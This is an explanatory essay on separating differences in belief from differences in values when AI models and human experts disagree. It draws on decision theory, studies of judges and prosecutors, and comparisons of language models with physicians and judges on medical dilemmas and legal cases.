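Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a short proof that the problem is general. Let *μ*(*s*) be the probability someone assigns to state *s*, and *uₛ*(*f*) the value to them of what option *f* yields in that state. They choose the option with the highest total

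Σ *μ*(*s*) × *uₛ*(*f*).

Suppose we replace the person's belief *μ* with any other belief *μ′* that gives every state some chance, and multiply the person's values in each state *s* by *μ*(*s*)/*μ′*(*s*). Belief times value stays the same in every state, so every option has the same total as before. A person with the new beliefs and values would make exactly the same choices as a person with the old ones.

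The usual solution is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. Leonard Savage, a founder of this branch of decision theory, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists have replied that the problem is harmless, since both descriptions predict the same choices. Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's belief for reasons other than predicting that person's choices. An investor, for example, asks an estate agent about future house prices to guide her own purchases. Likewise, a patient may want the AI's probability of cancer so that they can apply their own threshold.

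Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the man enters a trial that gives him an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which it was, so her bets on whether he got the drug show her beliefs. She makes one bet supposing that he recovers and another supposing that he does not.

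Suppose her bets imply a 75% chance that he received the drug if he recovers and a 43.75% chance if he does not. These must average 50%, which happens only if she gives recovery a 20% chance overall. A quarter of that 20%, or 5%, falls in the placebo half of the trial, so she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering without the drug, which the insurance could not show.

The method requires a new assumption, that she does not care which treatment he had. Side effects from the drug would undermine this assumption. The method also assumes that she knows the odds of receiving the drug and revises her beliefs as probability theory requires. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, which also replace a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend.

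A similar question could work with an AI. The hospital might tell it that a blood test came back positive, but that there was an even chance the laboratory had issued a random result. The hospital would then ask how likely the result was to be genuine, supposing first that the nodule is cancer and then that it is harmless. The downsides of a biopsy do not affect either answer.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

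The two AIs in the table both choose well, given what they believe and want. The ambiguity is much worse if the AI might also choose badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this ambiguity as a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. The planner *p* covers everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and false beliefs. The agent's policy *π* is what it does in every situation, and a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = *π*. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so more observation cannot help.

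Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the policy regardless of the reward. Behaviour by itself therefore rules out no goal at all. They give three ways of splitting any policy that are plainly unhelpful, or "degenerate". Applied to the AI that recommends a biopsy whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1.25, they are:

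- The AI wants nothing, and its planner issues those recommendations regardless.
- The AI gets a reward of 1 for each recommendation it in fact makes and 0 for any other, and it always picks the highest reward.
- The AI gets −1 for each recommendation it in fact makes and 0 for any other, and it always picks the lowest reward.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy cannot be much simpler than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward function yields the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is among the simplest pairs that fit.

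Choosing the simplest explanation of an AI's decisions does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. An AI that wants patients to live and chooses sensibly is therefore about as simple as one that wants them to die and systematically picks whatever it thinks will save them.

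Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would call reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair. The results also depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the reasonable pair the shortest program. The reversed goal is harder to dismiss, because flipping a sign adds little to the length of a program in any ordinary language.

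People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. The philosopher Donald Davidson had similarly treated choice as the joint product of how much people value the possible results and how strongly they expect them, so an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that Davidson thought attributing beliefs correctly requires principles of coherence and rationality.

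A hospital can reasonably assume that its AI is trying to help patients and is not systematically defeating its own aims. These assumptions rule out the degenerate pairs, but they do not distinguish between the two AIs in the table, since both want to help patients and choose sensibly. To tell them apart, the hospital needs a further assumption or another kind of evidence.

### Fixing the base rate or the stakes

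One way to get such evidence is to give the AI a figure for one of the two parts. Suppose the hospital tells both AIs that its patients have one cancer for every 20 harmless nodules. The first AI lowers its prior odds and then agrees with the panel on every scan, but the second changes nothing. If the hospital instead tells both to use *r* = 4, the second AI then agrees with the panel and the first changes nothing.

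The hospital has to supply the figure itself, because telling the AIs only how much it has changed does not distinguish them. If both AIs learn that cancer is twice as common in this town as they had assumed, each doubles its prior odds. If they learn that the needle is twice as dangerous for a particular patient, each halves its *r*. In both cases they still agree on every scan, so the hospital still cannot tell which is which.

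The method also requires the AI to accept the new figure and keep everything else fixed. The models in Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis tasks did not always seem to do this.

When the answer is an estimate rather than a yes or no, varying the quality of the evidence can help show which part differs. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, studied models of how people judge things like the angle of a tilted bar. In these models, the reported angle depends on which angles people expect and on how much worse they consider large errors than small ones. When all the trials are about equally clear, many combinations of expectations and weighting of errors can explain the same answers. Hahn and colleagues proved that varying the clarity usually makes it possible to tell these combinations apart, because they predict different changes in the errors.

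They tested this on an experiment that had shown people the bar for 20 to 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at one duration, the best and worst candidate penalties for error usually differed in fit by less than 5 on a logarithmic scale. With the same number of trials split between two very different durations, the difference could exceed 20. But the method assumes that the penalty for an error grows as some power of its size, and it has exceptions, including one widely used model of how people judge time intervals, which stays ambiguous however many levels of clarity the experiment includes.

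Blurring the scans would not separate the two AIs in the same way, because a blurred scan has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 but both AIs would still require a ratio of 1.25.

### Asking people what they believe

No one can be sure that a prosecutor or doctor told to use a new error-cost ratio will do so, but researchers can ask them what they believe and compare the answers with their decisions. *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime* (Harrington, Murdock and Shaffer, 2026) does this with prosecutors in North Carolina.

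Suppose a prosecutor seeks prison for a low-risk older defendant but not for a high-risk younger one. She may misjudge their risks, or she may believe young people deserve a second chance. To distinguish these explanations, Harrington and colleagues asked 162 prosecutors how often defendants of various ages and criminal records are rearrested for violence within five years of release, then linked the answers to the 104,039 cases those prosecutors had handled.

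In the 2023 working paper *Prediction Mistakes in the Criminal Justice System*, prosecutors underestimated by a factor of two how much violent rearrest falls with age and overestimated by a factor of four how much it rises with a longer record. Prosecutors who most overestimated the effect of a record also sought prison relatively more often for defendants with long records, which suggests that their beliefs affected their decisions.

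Correcting the prosecutors' beliefs would not have made them treat everyone according to risk. Harrington and colleagues estimated that it would narrow the gap in incarceration rates between defendants over 50 and those under 20 by 1.5 percentage points, but that prosecutors would still imprison older defendants relatively more often. They attribute the remaining difference to other aims, such as sparing young people the harm of prison. Even so, replacing a prosecutor in the least accurate fifth with one in the most accurate fifth would cut violent rearrests by 8.5% and incarceration by 5.4%.

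This method also assumes that prosecutors who overestimated the risk posed by older defendants did not have other reasons to want harsher punishment for them. If they did, some of the difference attributed to belief would come from attitude. Harrington and colleagues found no systematic relationship between the prosecutors' beliefs and their politics or demographics, which is reassuring but only indirect evidence for the assumption. They also gave the prosecutors invented cases in which the defendant's age varied at random, and the sentences prosecutors preferred changed with age as their stated beliefs predicted.

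### Ruling out some explanations

Researchers who cannot question the decision-makers can use the record of decisions to rule out some explanations, without trying to find the correct one. Economists call this partial identification. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, applied it to New York City judges, who decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at liberty. The judges are asked to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

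A judge's decisions may differ from a statistical model's because the judge misjudges the risk, weighs the errors differently or has noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the file. In his 2022 working paper, Rambachan shows that either of two problems can make a mistake impossible to detect. Every characteristic of a defendant might affect how the judge weighs the errors, and nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so their behaviour could have been anything. His method needs an assumption to deal with each problem.

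To separate a judge's costs from the judge's estimate of risk, the researcher lists the characteristics that may affect the costs, such as race and age, and assumes that all others, such as a history of missed court dates, affect only the estimate of risk. The researcher also can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Rambachan addresses this with data from New York, which assigns judges to cases almost at random. Lenient and strict judges there see similar defendants, so the behaviour of those released by lenient judges limits how badly those detained by a strict judge could have behaved.

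The test then looks for defendants whom the judge must have ranked in the wrong order. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age, a judge releases some with many missed court dates, and 40% of them fail to appear. The same judge detains some with few missed dates, and at most 30% of them would have failed to appear. A judge with accurate beliefs releases people whose risk is below some threshold and detains those above it. The threshold would have to be at least 40% to explain the releases and at most 30% to explain the detentions, which is impossible. Neither the judge's error-cost ratio nor anything the judge noticed in the courtroom could explain both sets of decisions.

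Rambachan tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. After adjusting for the number of tests, he found systematic mistakes by five judges if both race and age could affect costs, six if only race could, and eight if race and the seriousness of the charge could. His published estimate that at least 20% of judges make such mistakes is based on these results. The mistakes were mostly about the defendants with the lowest and highest risks, whom these judges treated as more alike than they were.

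A judge who overstated every defendant's odds fourfold would pass this test, because the error would have the same effect as a different threshold. The method can compare how far a judge's beliefs are off for two groups with the same costs, because the unknown ratio cancels out, but it cannot detect a uniform error. It also depends on the researcher's list of characteristics. A judge who detained people with missed court dates because the judge thought they deserved it, whatever their current risk, could look mistaken about risk when the difference was in values.

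Martin and Marx (2022), in *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments*, derive the opposite test: conditions on average outcomes that show prejudice no matter what decision-makers learned about each person. Rambachan credits an earlier version of their work with showing that choices alone cannot distinguish preferences from prior beliefs. His own method reveals more because it uses characteristics that he assumes affect only beliefs.

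A hospital could apply Rambachan's approach to the biopsy case if it can name something that affects only beliefs. The make of the scanner is a good candidate, since nobody would consider a missed cancer worse because of the machine that took the scan. If the AI recommends biopsies for low-risk nodules scanned on one make but recommends waiting on riskier nodules scanned on another, it is probably making a mistake about risk.

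### Failing to act on beliefs and preferences

An AI may also make a bad choice by failing to act on its own beliefs and preferences, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did when Sun and colleagues switched off its reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues investigated this third source of failure in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026). They had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, navigate a simple text maze in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The study covers 200 attempts and 3,194 moves.

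Okcu and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to extract information from a model's internal activity, to estimate what the model believed about its location, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They estimated its preferences from the moves it chose. The belief–action gap is the value, according to those preferences, that the model lost by making its chosen move instead of the best move given its estimated beliefs. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

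Reasoning did not narrow the gap by giving the model a clearer idea of its position. The probes found its exact location 34.8% of the time before it reasoned and only 13.1% of the time afterwards. The model's stated beliefs also changed little when it switched its preferred move. It made 682 such switches while reasoning, and only 14 of them came with a change in whether any of its six answers about the maze was right. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

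The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. The estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of moves in new situations without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from poor estimates of what the model wanted. Estimating preferences this way also assumes that the model tends to choose what it values, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The wall examples are easier to interpret, because no plausible preference would lead a model trying to reach the goal to walk into a wall, but three illustrations cannot show how often this happens.

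An intervention gives further reason to think that something besides beliefs and preferences affects the model's choices. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence that called its second-choice move correct but gave no information about the maze. The model switched to that move in 62.5% of cases even when it had assigned at least 95% probability to its original move, and in every case when it had assigned that move less than 70%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

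Suppose the AI reading the scan estimates a 12% chance of cancer, accepts the panel's *r* of 4 and recommends a biopsy anyway. In the hospital's records, that recommendation looks the same as one from an AI with an *r* of 8.

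## Medical dilemmas and court rulings in which the facts are held fixed

Some researchers compare the recommendations of an AI and a group of experts after giving both the same written case, so that neither side can rely on a scan or document the other lacks. Recent experiments use medical dilemmas and court cases, and researchers often attribute the remaining differences to values.

Two readers of the same patient file can still hold different beliefs about what will happen next. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma imagine a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach problem. The doctor suspects the stomach and recommends outpatient follow-up, while an AI system flags a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. Even if both had read the same record, they would disagree in belief.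 Pozzi and Jongsma add that medical decisions are rarely about facts alone, so finding out which side is more accurate will not settle every such dispute. An experimenter who wants to measure values must first rule out differences in belief like this one.

### Fifty medical dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to build cases that clinical evidence would not decide. Each of their 50 cases describes a patient and two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different values. The values are the four principles medical ethicists commonly use: autonomy (letting patients decide about their own care), beneficence (doing what is best for them), nonmaleficence (not causing foreseeable harm) and justice (weighing one patient's good fairly against the public's). Medical ethicists deliberately leave these unranked, so reasonable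 doctors can differ when the principles conflict.

In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She could survive, but it is too early to know whether she would be severely disabled. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are disproportionate. The doctor must either insert a new central line and continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube today and provide comfort care.

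GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, using published ones as inspiration. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the decision depended mainly on clinical evidence, or because the patient's capacity to decide or a relative's authority already settled it.

In January 2026 Chandak and colleagues put each case to 12 models ten times, telling them to answer as an experienced physician. Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once. The researchers measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. Across the cases, 11 of the 12 models had a median entropy of 0. The physicians' median was 0.855, the entropy of an 18–7 split.

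The models' entropy measures how much one model's answers to the same case vary, while the physicians' entropy measures how much 25 people differ from one another. A physician who answered the same case ten times might also have given the same answer each time. It is fairer to compare how often two decision-makers chose the same option. Depending on the pair, two models agreed on 60% to 92% of the cases, two physicians on 38% to 82%, and a model and a physician on 28% to 76%.

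In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, so there was little consensus for an AI to depart from. If 13 physicians choose one option and 12 the other, a model that recommends the second differs from most of the panel, but it would match the majority if one of the 13 switched. Chandak and colleagues raise the more practical worry that a hospital using a single model might give every such patient the recommendation that 12 of the 25 physicians favoured, with no second opinion.

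### Estimating how much each value counts

To infer values from choices, Chandak and colleagues labelled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) each of the four values. For each case they subtracted the second option's labels from the first's, which gives four differences, *Δ*. They then found the four weights, *w*, that best predicted a decision-maker's choices from

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*ₐ*Δ*ₐ + *w*ᵦ*Δ*ᵦ + *w*ₙ*Δ*ₙ + *w*ⱼ*Δ*ⱼ,

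where *p* is the share of answers that chose the first option and the subscripts stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. In one psychiatric case, holding a patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. A decision-maker who repeatedly chose options like that would get high weights for the first two values and low weights for the others.

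The last step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%. The table shows these shares for the physicians' pooled votes and for some of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested later, in July 2026.

| | Autonomy (%) | Beneficence (%) | Nonmaleficence (%) | Justice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
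| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8 | 16.1 | 32.0 | 39.1 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1 | 43.1 | 8.5 | 40.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0 | 68.7 | 13.3 | 5.9 |

Chandak and colleagues then compared how far each model's shares were from the pooled physicians' shares with how far individual physicians were from the rest of the panel. They counted eight of the 12 models as within the physicians' range because these were no farther away than 95% of physicians. The other four, Sonar Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2, all gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians did. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 instead gave more weight mainly to beneficence, Sonar Pro to justice and nonmaleficence, and Grok 4 to justice and beneficence.

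The physicians' range is based on distance from the panel, regardless of direction. Five physicians gave autonomy a share above 60%, which widens the range, so a model that gives autonomy far less weight than the panel can still count as within it. All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did. Six gave it less than any individual physician, and two of those six, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6, count as within the range. The estimates for individual physicians are rough, since each rests on only 50 choices. But Chandak and colleagues also used a different statistical model, which put eight of the 12 models outside the range with a probability above 85%.

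The results also apply only to the versions tested. GPT-5.6 Sol gave autonomy about twice the share that GPT-5.2 did, which put it just within the range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

### Whether the weights measure values

The weights depend on labels that physicians often disagreed about. Eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, and any two of them gave the same label 59% of the time on average. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought an option affected a value and the other thought it did not. When the researchers refitted the weights with the new labels, six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and two kept the same ranking of all four values. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The study therefore gives better evidence about which models resemble the panel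 than about which value a given model ranks highest.

A more basic problem is that a belief about prognosis can look like a value. Suppose two doctors have a patient who is reluctant to have surgery. Both would recommend it anyway if they expected it to add at least two years of life. One expects five years and recommends surgery. The other expects one year and recommends against it. Their values are the same, but the labels record only that surgery promotes beneficence, not how much. The fitted weights would therefore suggest that the first doctor cares more about beneficence and the second more about autonomy.

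Adding more cases would not remove this error if one doctor is generally more optimistic about treatment, because the same difference would recur across cases. An AI that overestimated the benefits of treatment could have a profile like GPT-5.2's, with a high weight on beneficence and a low weight on autonomy. The data cannot show whether that happened. In the case of the premature baby, for instance, the file does not specify the severity of her disability, so each reader has to guess.

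The physicians who reviewed the drafts reduced this problem by rejecting cases that depended mainly on evidence, but they could not eliminate it. Doctors' beliefs about treatment vary, and Chandak and colleagues cite research showing that these beliefs predict regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences do. One remedy would be to ask each physician and each model both what to do and how likely the baby is to be severely disabled, much as Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities before fitting costs to diagnoses. The file could also state the probability, although some readers might not believe it.

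Another of the study's experiments gives more direct evidence that the models respond to values. When the researchers reworded the ethically important phrases in each case, three models changed their recommendations less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. When the researchers reversed the meaning of those phrases, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, the models changed their recommendations 23% of the time. A patient's preference for a treatment does not make it more likely to work, so beliefs about prognosis can't easily explain that kind of change. However, most recommendations stayed the same after the reversal.

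The models' written answers mentioned, on average, 86% of the values at stake in a case, with the values on each side counting equally, so their low weights for autonomy do not seem to come from overlooking it. A model can discuss a patient's wishes at length and still recommend against them almost every time.

### A war-crimes appeal

Appeals also let researchers hold the facts fixed, because the judges usually work from a written record. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal question, supported or opposed the lower court's decision. The defendant's character influenced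 the judges more than the precedent did, the opposite of what law professors had predicted.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but the defendant's character did not. Law students in the original experiment had responded the same way, while the 31 judges in the comparison had done the opposite. Posner and Saran call the model a "formalist", meaning a judge who applies legal rules without regard to sympathy or fairness.

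The researchers also tried to make the model behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the paper, describes prompts that asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule or told it to take sympathy into account. The model sometimes acknowledged that the defendant was sympathetic but dismissed this as legally irrelevant. It had evidently noticed the same facts as the judges but given them no weight.

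### A car accident and two kinds of law

In a second experiment, 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied to a fictitious car accident (Klerman and Spamann 2024, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*). The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Some judges had to decide as a Wyoming court would, using a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others had to decide as a South Dakota court would, using a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which in a case like this is usually the state where both parties live.

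The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. Klerman and Spamann (2021) observe in a draft of the paper that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. The judges had 50 minutes, and there was no evidence that sympathy for either party affected the result.

Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 in a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). The model reached the legally correct outcome in every decision, compared with 52% for the judges. The follow-up uses Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as a departure from the law, but allows that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives.

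The perfect score comes from one case, in which the researchers could identify the correct outcome. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and differed from people's judgments. A model can therefore follow a clear rule every time and still be unreliable at interpreting an ambiguous contract.

### When models have to balance law against justice

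Both of those experiments tested what a decision-maker does by default. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, also varied the models' instructions. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In the cases they used, a legal rule conflicted with the just outcome in the particular circumstances.

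The people balanced legal rules against justice, but the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasons, and models told to decide according to justice disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Prompts to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making one, made the models somewhat less rigid, but they were still much more rigid than people.

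This makes it less clear that the models value law above justice. A decision-maker with a settled preference for rules should give them some weight even when asked to do justice, but the models' priorities seem to have come largely from the instruction. If a court found that its AI disagreed with its judges, it would need to check whether the judges would also change their rulings if told to consider only the law.

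### Two explanations of the judges' rulings

One explanation of these results is that the judges made mistakes. In the car-accident case, judges with the same instructions gave different answers to a technical question about which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann also found that some judges favoured the traditional rule even when the looser standard applied, perhaps because they misread the instructions or fell back on a rule they knew better. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner, in a 2026 lecture, said the judges had occasionally made factual or legal errors while the AI models had made none. On this explanation, the judges and the model disagreed in belief about what the law required.

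The other explanation is that the judges weighed something the model did not. In the car-accident case, judges who avoided the cap on damages may have understood the law but thought it unfair to deny an injured person full compensation. Posner and Saran favour an explanation of this kind for the war-crimes appeal. They argue that judges' willingness to depart from a rule that would produce a bad result is a strength, and they doubt that people often want a judge to follow rules strictly.

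The argument relies partly on the law students. If experienced judges are generally better judges than students, and GPT-4o decides as students do, then GPT-4o is probably a worse judge. But students could be worse judges overall and still be better at the experiment's task, which was to apply a precedent in a short time. Experience can leave people with habits, such as reaching for an old rule, as well as wisdom.

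The precedent in the war-crimes case is also weak evidence that the judges erred, because Spamann and Kloehn deliberately chose a weak precedent. A careful judge could have decided that it did not bind the tribunal and ruled the other way. The effect of sympathy is harder to defend as a reading of the law, because that judge would still need a reason to treat a sympathetic defendant differently from an unsympathetic one.

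Researchers could help separate the two explanations by telling the judges which state's law applies and that it caps damages, then asking them to decide again. Judges who had misunderstood the law should now apply the cap, while judges who thought the cap unjust might still try to avoid it. Asking judges for their reasons would be less reliable, because judges who depart from a rule have an incentive to say they were applying the law.

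Posner says that the models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasons that judges give in their opinions, and not from whatever else influenced the judges. If so, an AI that follows the rules strictly may be departing from judges' decisions while agreeing with their stated reasons. Anyone who says that the AI has diverged from expert consensus should therefore specify whether they mean the decisions or the stated reasons.

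### What the judge's role requires

Even if researchers knew exactly why each judge ruled as they did, they would still need a standard for deciding which rulings were mistaken. That standard depends largely on what a judge's job is. Suppose a judge knowingly exceeds a legal cap on damages to compensate an injured driver in full, while GPT-5 applies the cap. If a judge's job is only to apply the law, the judge has made an error and GPT-5 has not. If the job includes preventing unjust results, the judge may be right, and a model that never considers fairness has left out part of its task.

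Whether a judge's departure from the expected answer can be defended also depends on the kind of law. The fixed rule in the car-accident case left little room for judgment, so the roughly 23% of judges who departed from it are hard to defend unless judges may sometimes set the law aside. The looser standard requires a judge to decide which relationship is most significant, so some departures may be legitimate uses of discretion. That defence does not cover judges who applied the fixed rule when their instructions called for the standard.

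Other researchers avoid choosing between these views of the role by treating the average judge as correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' criminal sentences with the judges' average, since nobody knows the correct sentence, and found that every model was closer to that average than the judges themselves were. This may show that the models are less erratic, but it can't show that their sentences are more just. If most judges were too harsh, an appropriately lenient model would score worse than one that copied their average. A model that ignored sympathy in the war-crimes appeal could also lose marks for doing what a formalist would call correct.

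*Judge AI* concludes that whether the model is a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that Posner and Saran say have "stumped scholars for centuries". Judges themselves may be unsure of the answers. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast about AI in adjudication, Frazier and Cox (2026) discuss Courtney Cox's argument that the debate over whether people have a right to a human decision has neglected this uncertainty about what a judge ought to do.

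Some disagreements about a judge's role are disagreements in belief. An AI and a judge may disagree, for example, about whether a particular state's law allows judges to consider a defendant's character. Lawyers can research that question, and the answer may show that the AI or the judge has misunderstood the job. If the two agree about what the law currently allows but still differ over how much freedom judges ought to have, they disagree in attitude. It is a further question whether one of those attitudes could itself be mistaken.

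Medicine also has role-defined standards, but they are hard to see in the 50 dilemmas because physicians rejected drafts that those standards already settled, such as cases that turned on a patient's capacity to decide or a relative's authority. A model that overrode a competent patient's refusal would be making an error by those standards, however much weight it gave to beneficence. In the remaining cases, both options were medically reasonable and the doctor's role required neither, so a model that chose differently from most of the physicians was not making that kind of error.

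People can also disagree about who should decide when the role leaves a choice open. Posner said that in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He could hold that view even if the AI's rulings were the same as a human judge's.

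## Terms that describe and evaluate at once

An analyst who labels every premise as empirical or value will eventually find one that seems to be both. A doctor who writes that another operation would be cruel both describes the suffering it would cause and condemns it. Cruel is a thick concept, which people use to describe and evaluate at once. They use thin concepts, such as good, wrong and ought, to evaluate with little or no description. If we hear only that an act was wrong, we know almost nothing about what happened, but if it was selfish, somebody must have put themselves ahead of other people.

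The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced these labels in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when one does apply, it often gives someone a reason to act.

Experts often use words that both describe and evaluate. Courts ask whether a driver was negligent, and hospitals ask whether a treatment is futile. If nobody can separate the description in these words from the evaluation, decomposition fails for some of the most important premises, because "this treatment is futile" would be both a descriptive premise and an evaluative one.

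### Description plus evaluation

Many philosophers accept separability, the view that a thick term combines a description and an evaluation that we can, at least in principle, separate. Stevenson and the British philosopher R. M. Hare held versions of it. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, spells out the simplest version using the word "tactful". On this version, an act is tactful if and only if it is T and is good in virtue of being T, where T stands for some set of non-evaluative properties, such as avoiding a subject that would upset the listener.

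If every thick term worked like this, decomposition would handle them easily. The analyst would enter "the remark was T" as an empirical premise and "remarks are good for being T" as a value premise, and ask each side about each premise separately.

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that the two premises are not so independent. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it was rude. If "rude" also condemns, people who agree on the facts cannot disagree about the evaluation. Hare's kind of reply uses "lewd", a word whose evaluation many people reject. Someone can agree that a dance was an overt sexual display without condemning it, even though other people would call it lewd as a criticism. Accepting the description therefore does not commit anyone to the criticism, and the same should hold for "rude".

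A weakness of the reply is that the dance may be lewd even if a person refuses to call it that, just as dried plums are prunes even if a person refuses to call them "prunes". But an analyst can allow for this by asking people who accept a description whether they also accept the criticism, rather than assuming that they must.

### McDowell's outsider

The best-known argument against separability comes from John McDowell's essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). McDowell imagines a close-knit community that admires a particular virtue, and an outsider who watches its members without trying to understand why they admire it. Philosophers usually set out the argument in roughly these steps:

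1. Suppose that a thick term consists of an evaluation plus a description that covers exactly the things the term applies to.
2. Then the outsider could learn the description alone and correctly predict how the community would apply the term to new cases.
3. But an outsider who had no grasp of why the community cares about the virtue could not do this.
4. So the term does not consist of an evaluation plus such a description.

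The argument depends on step 3. The philosopher Margaret Little offers some support for it with the word "cruel". Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a spinal tap, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spine, is not cruel even though it hurts. It is hard to say what the cruel acts share, and why the spinal tap differs from them, without using the idea of cruelty.

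Hare disagreed. He imagined a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities people call kind but does not esteem them. He thought this person could still predict that others would call someone with slightly different qualities kind. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that Hare assumed what he needed to prove, that those qualities are purely descriptive. Hare also seems to have misread his opponents. McDowell accepted that an outsider need not share the community's admiration, but held that the outsider must at least try to make sense of it.

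Williams made the same distinction. He thought an insightful observer could learn to anticipate how people use a concept without sharing their values, but only by grasping its "evaluative point" in imagination. For example, a doctor who believes in treating every patient to the end might learn to predict when her colleagues will call a treatment futile, because she understands what they want to spare their patients. Blomberg complains that neither philosopher explains how grasping an evaluation in this way differs from accepting it. The doctor's case suggests that the two do differ, since she would keep treating patients her colleagues would not.

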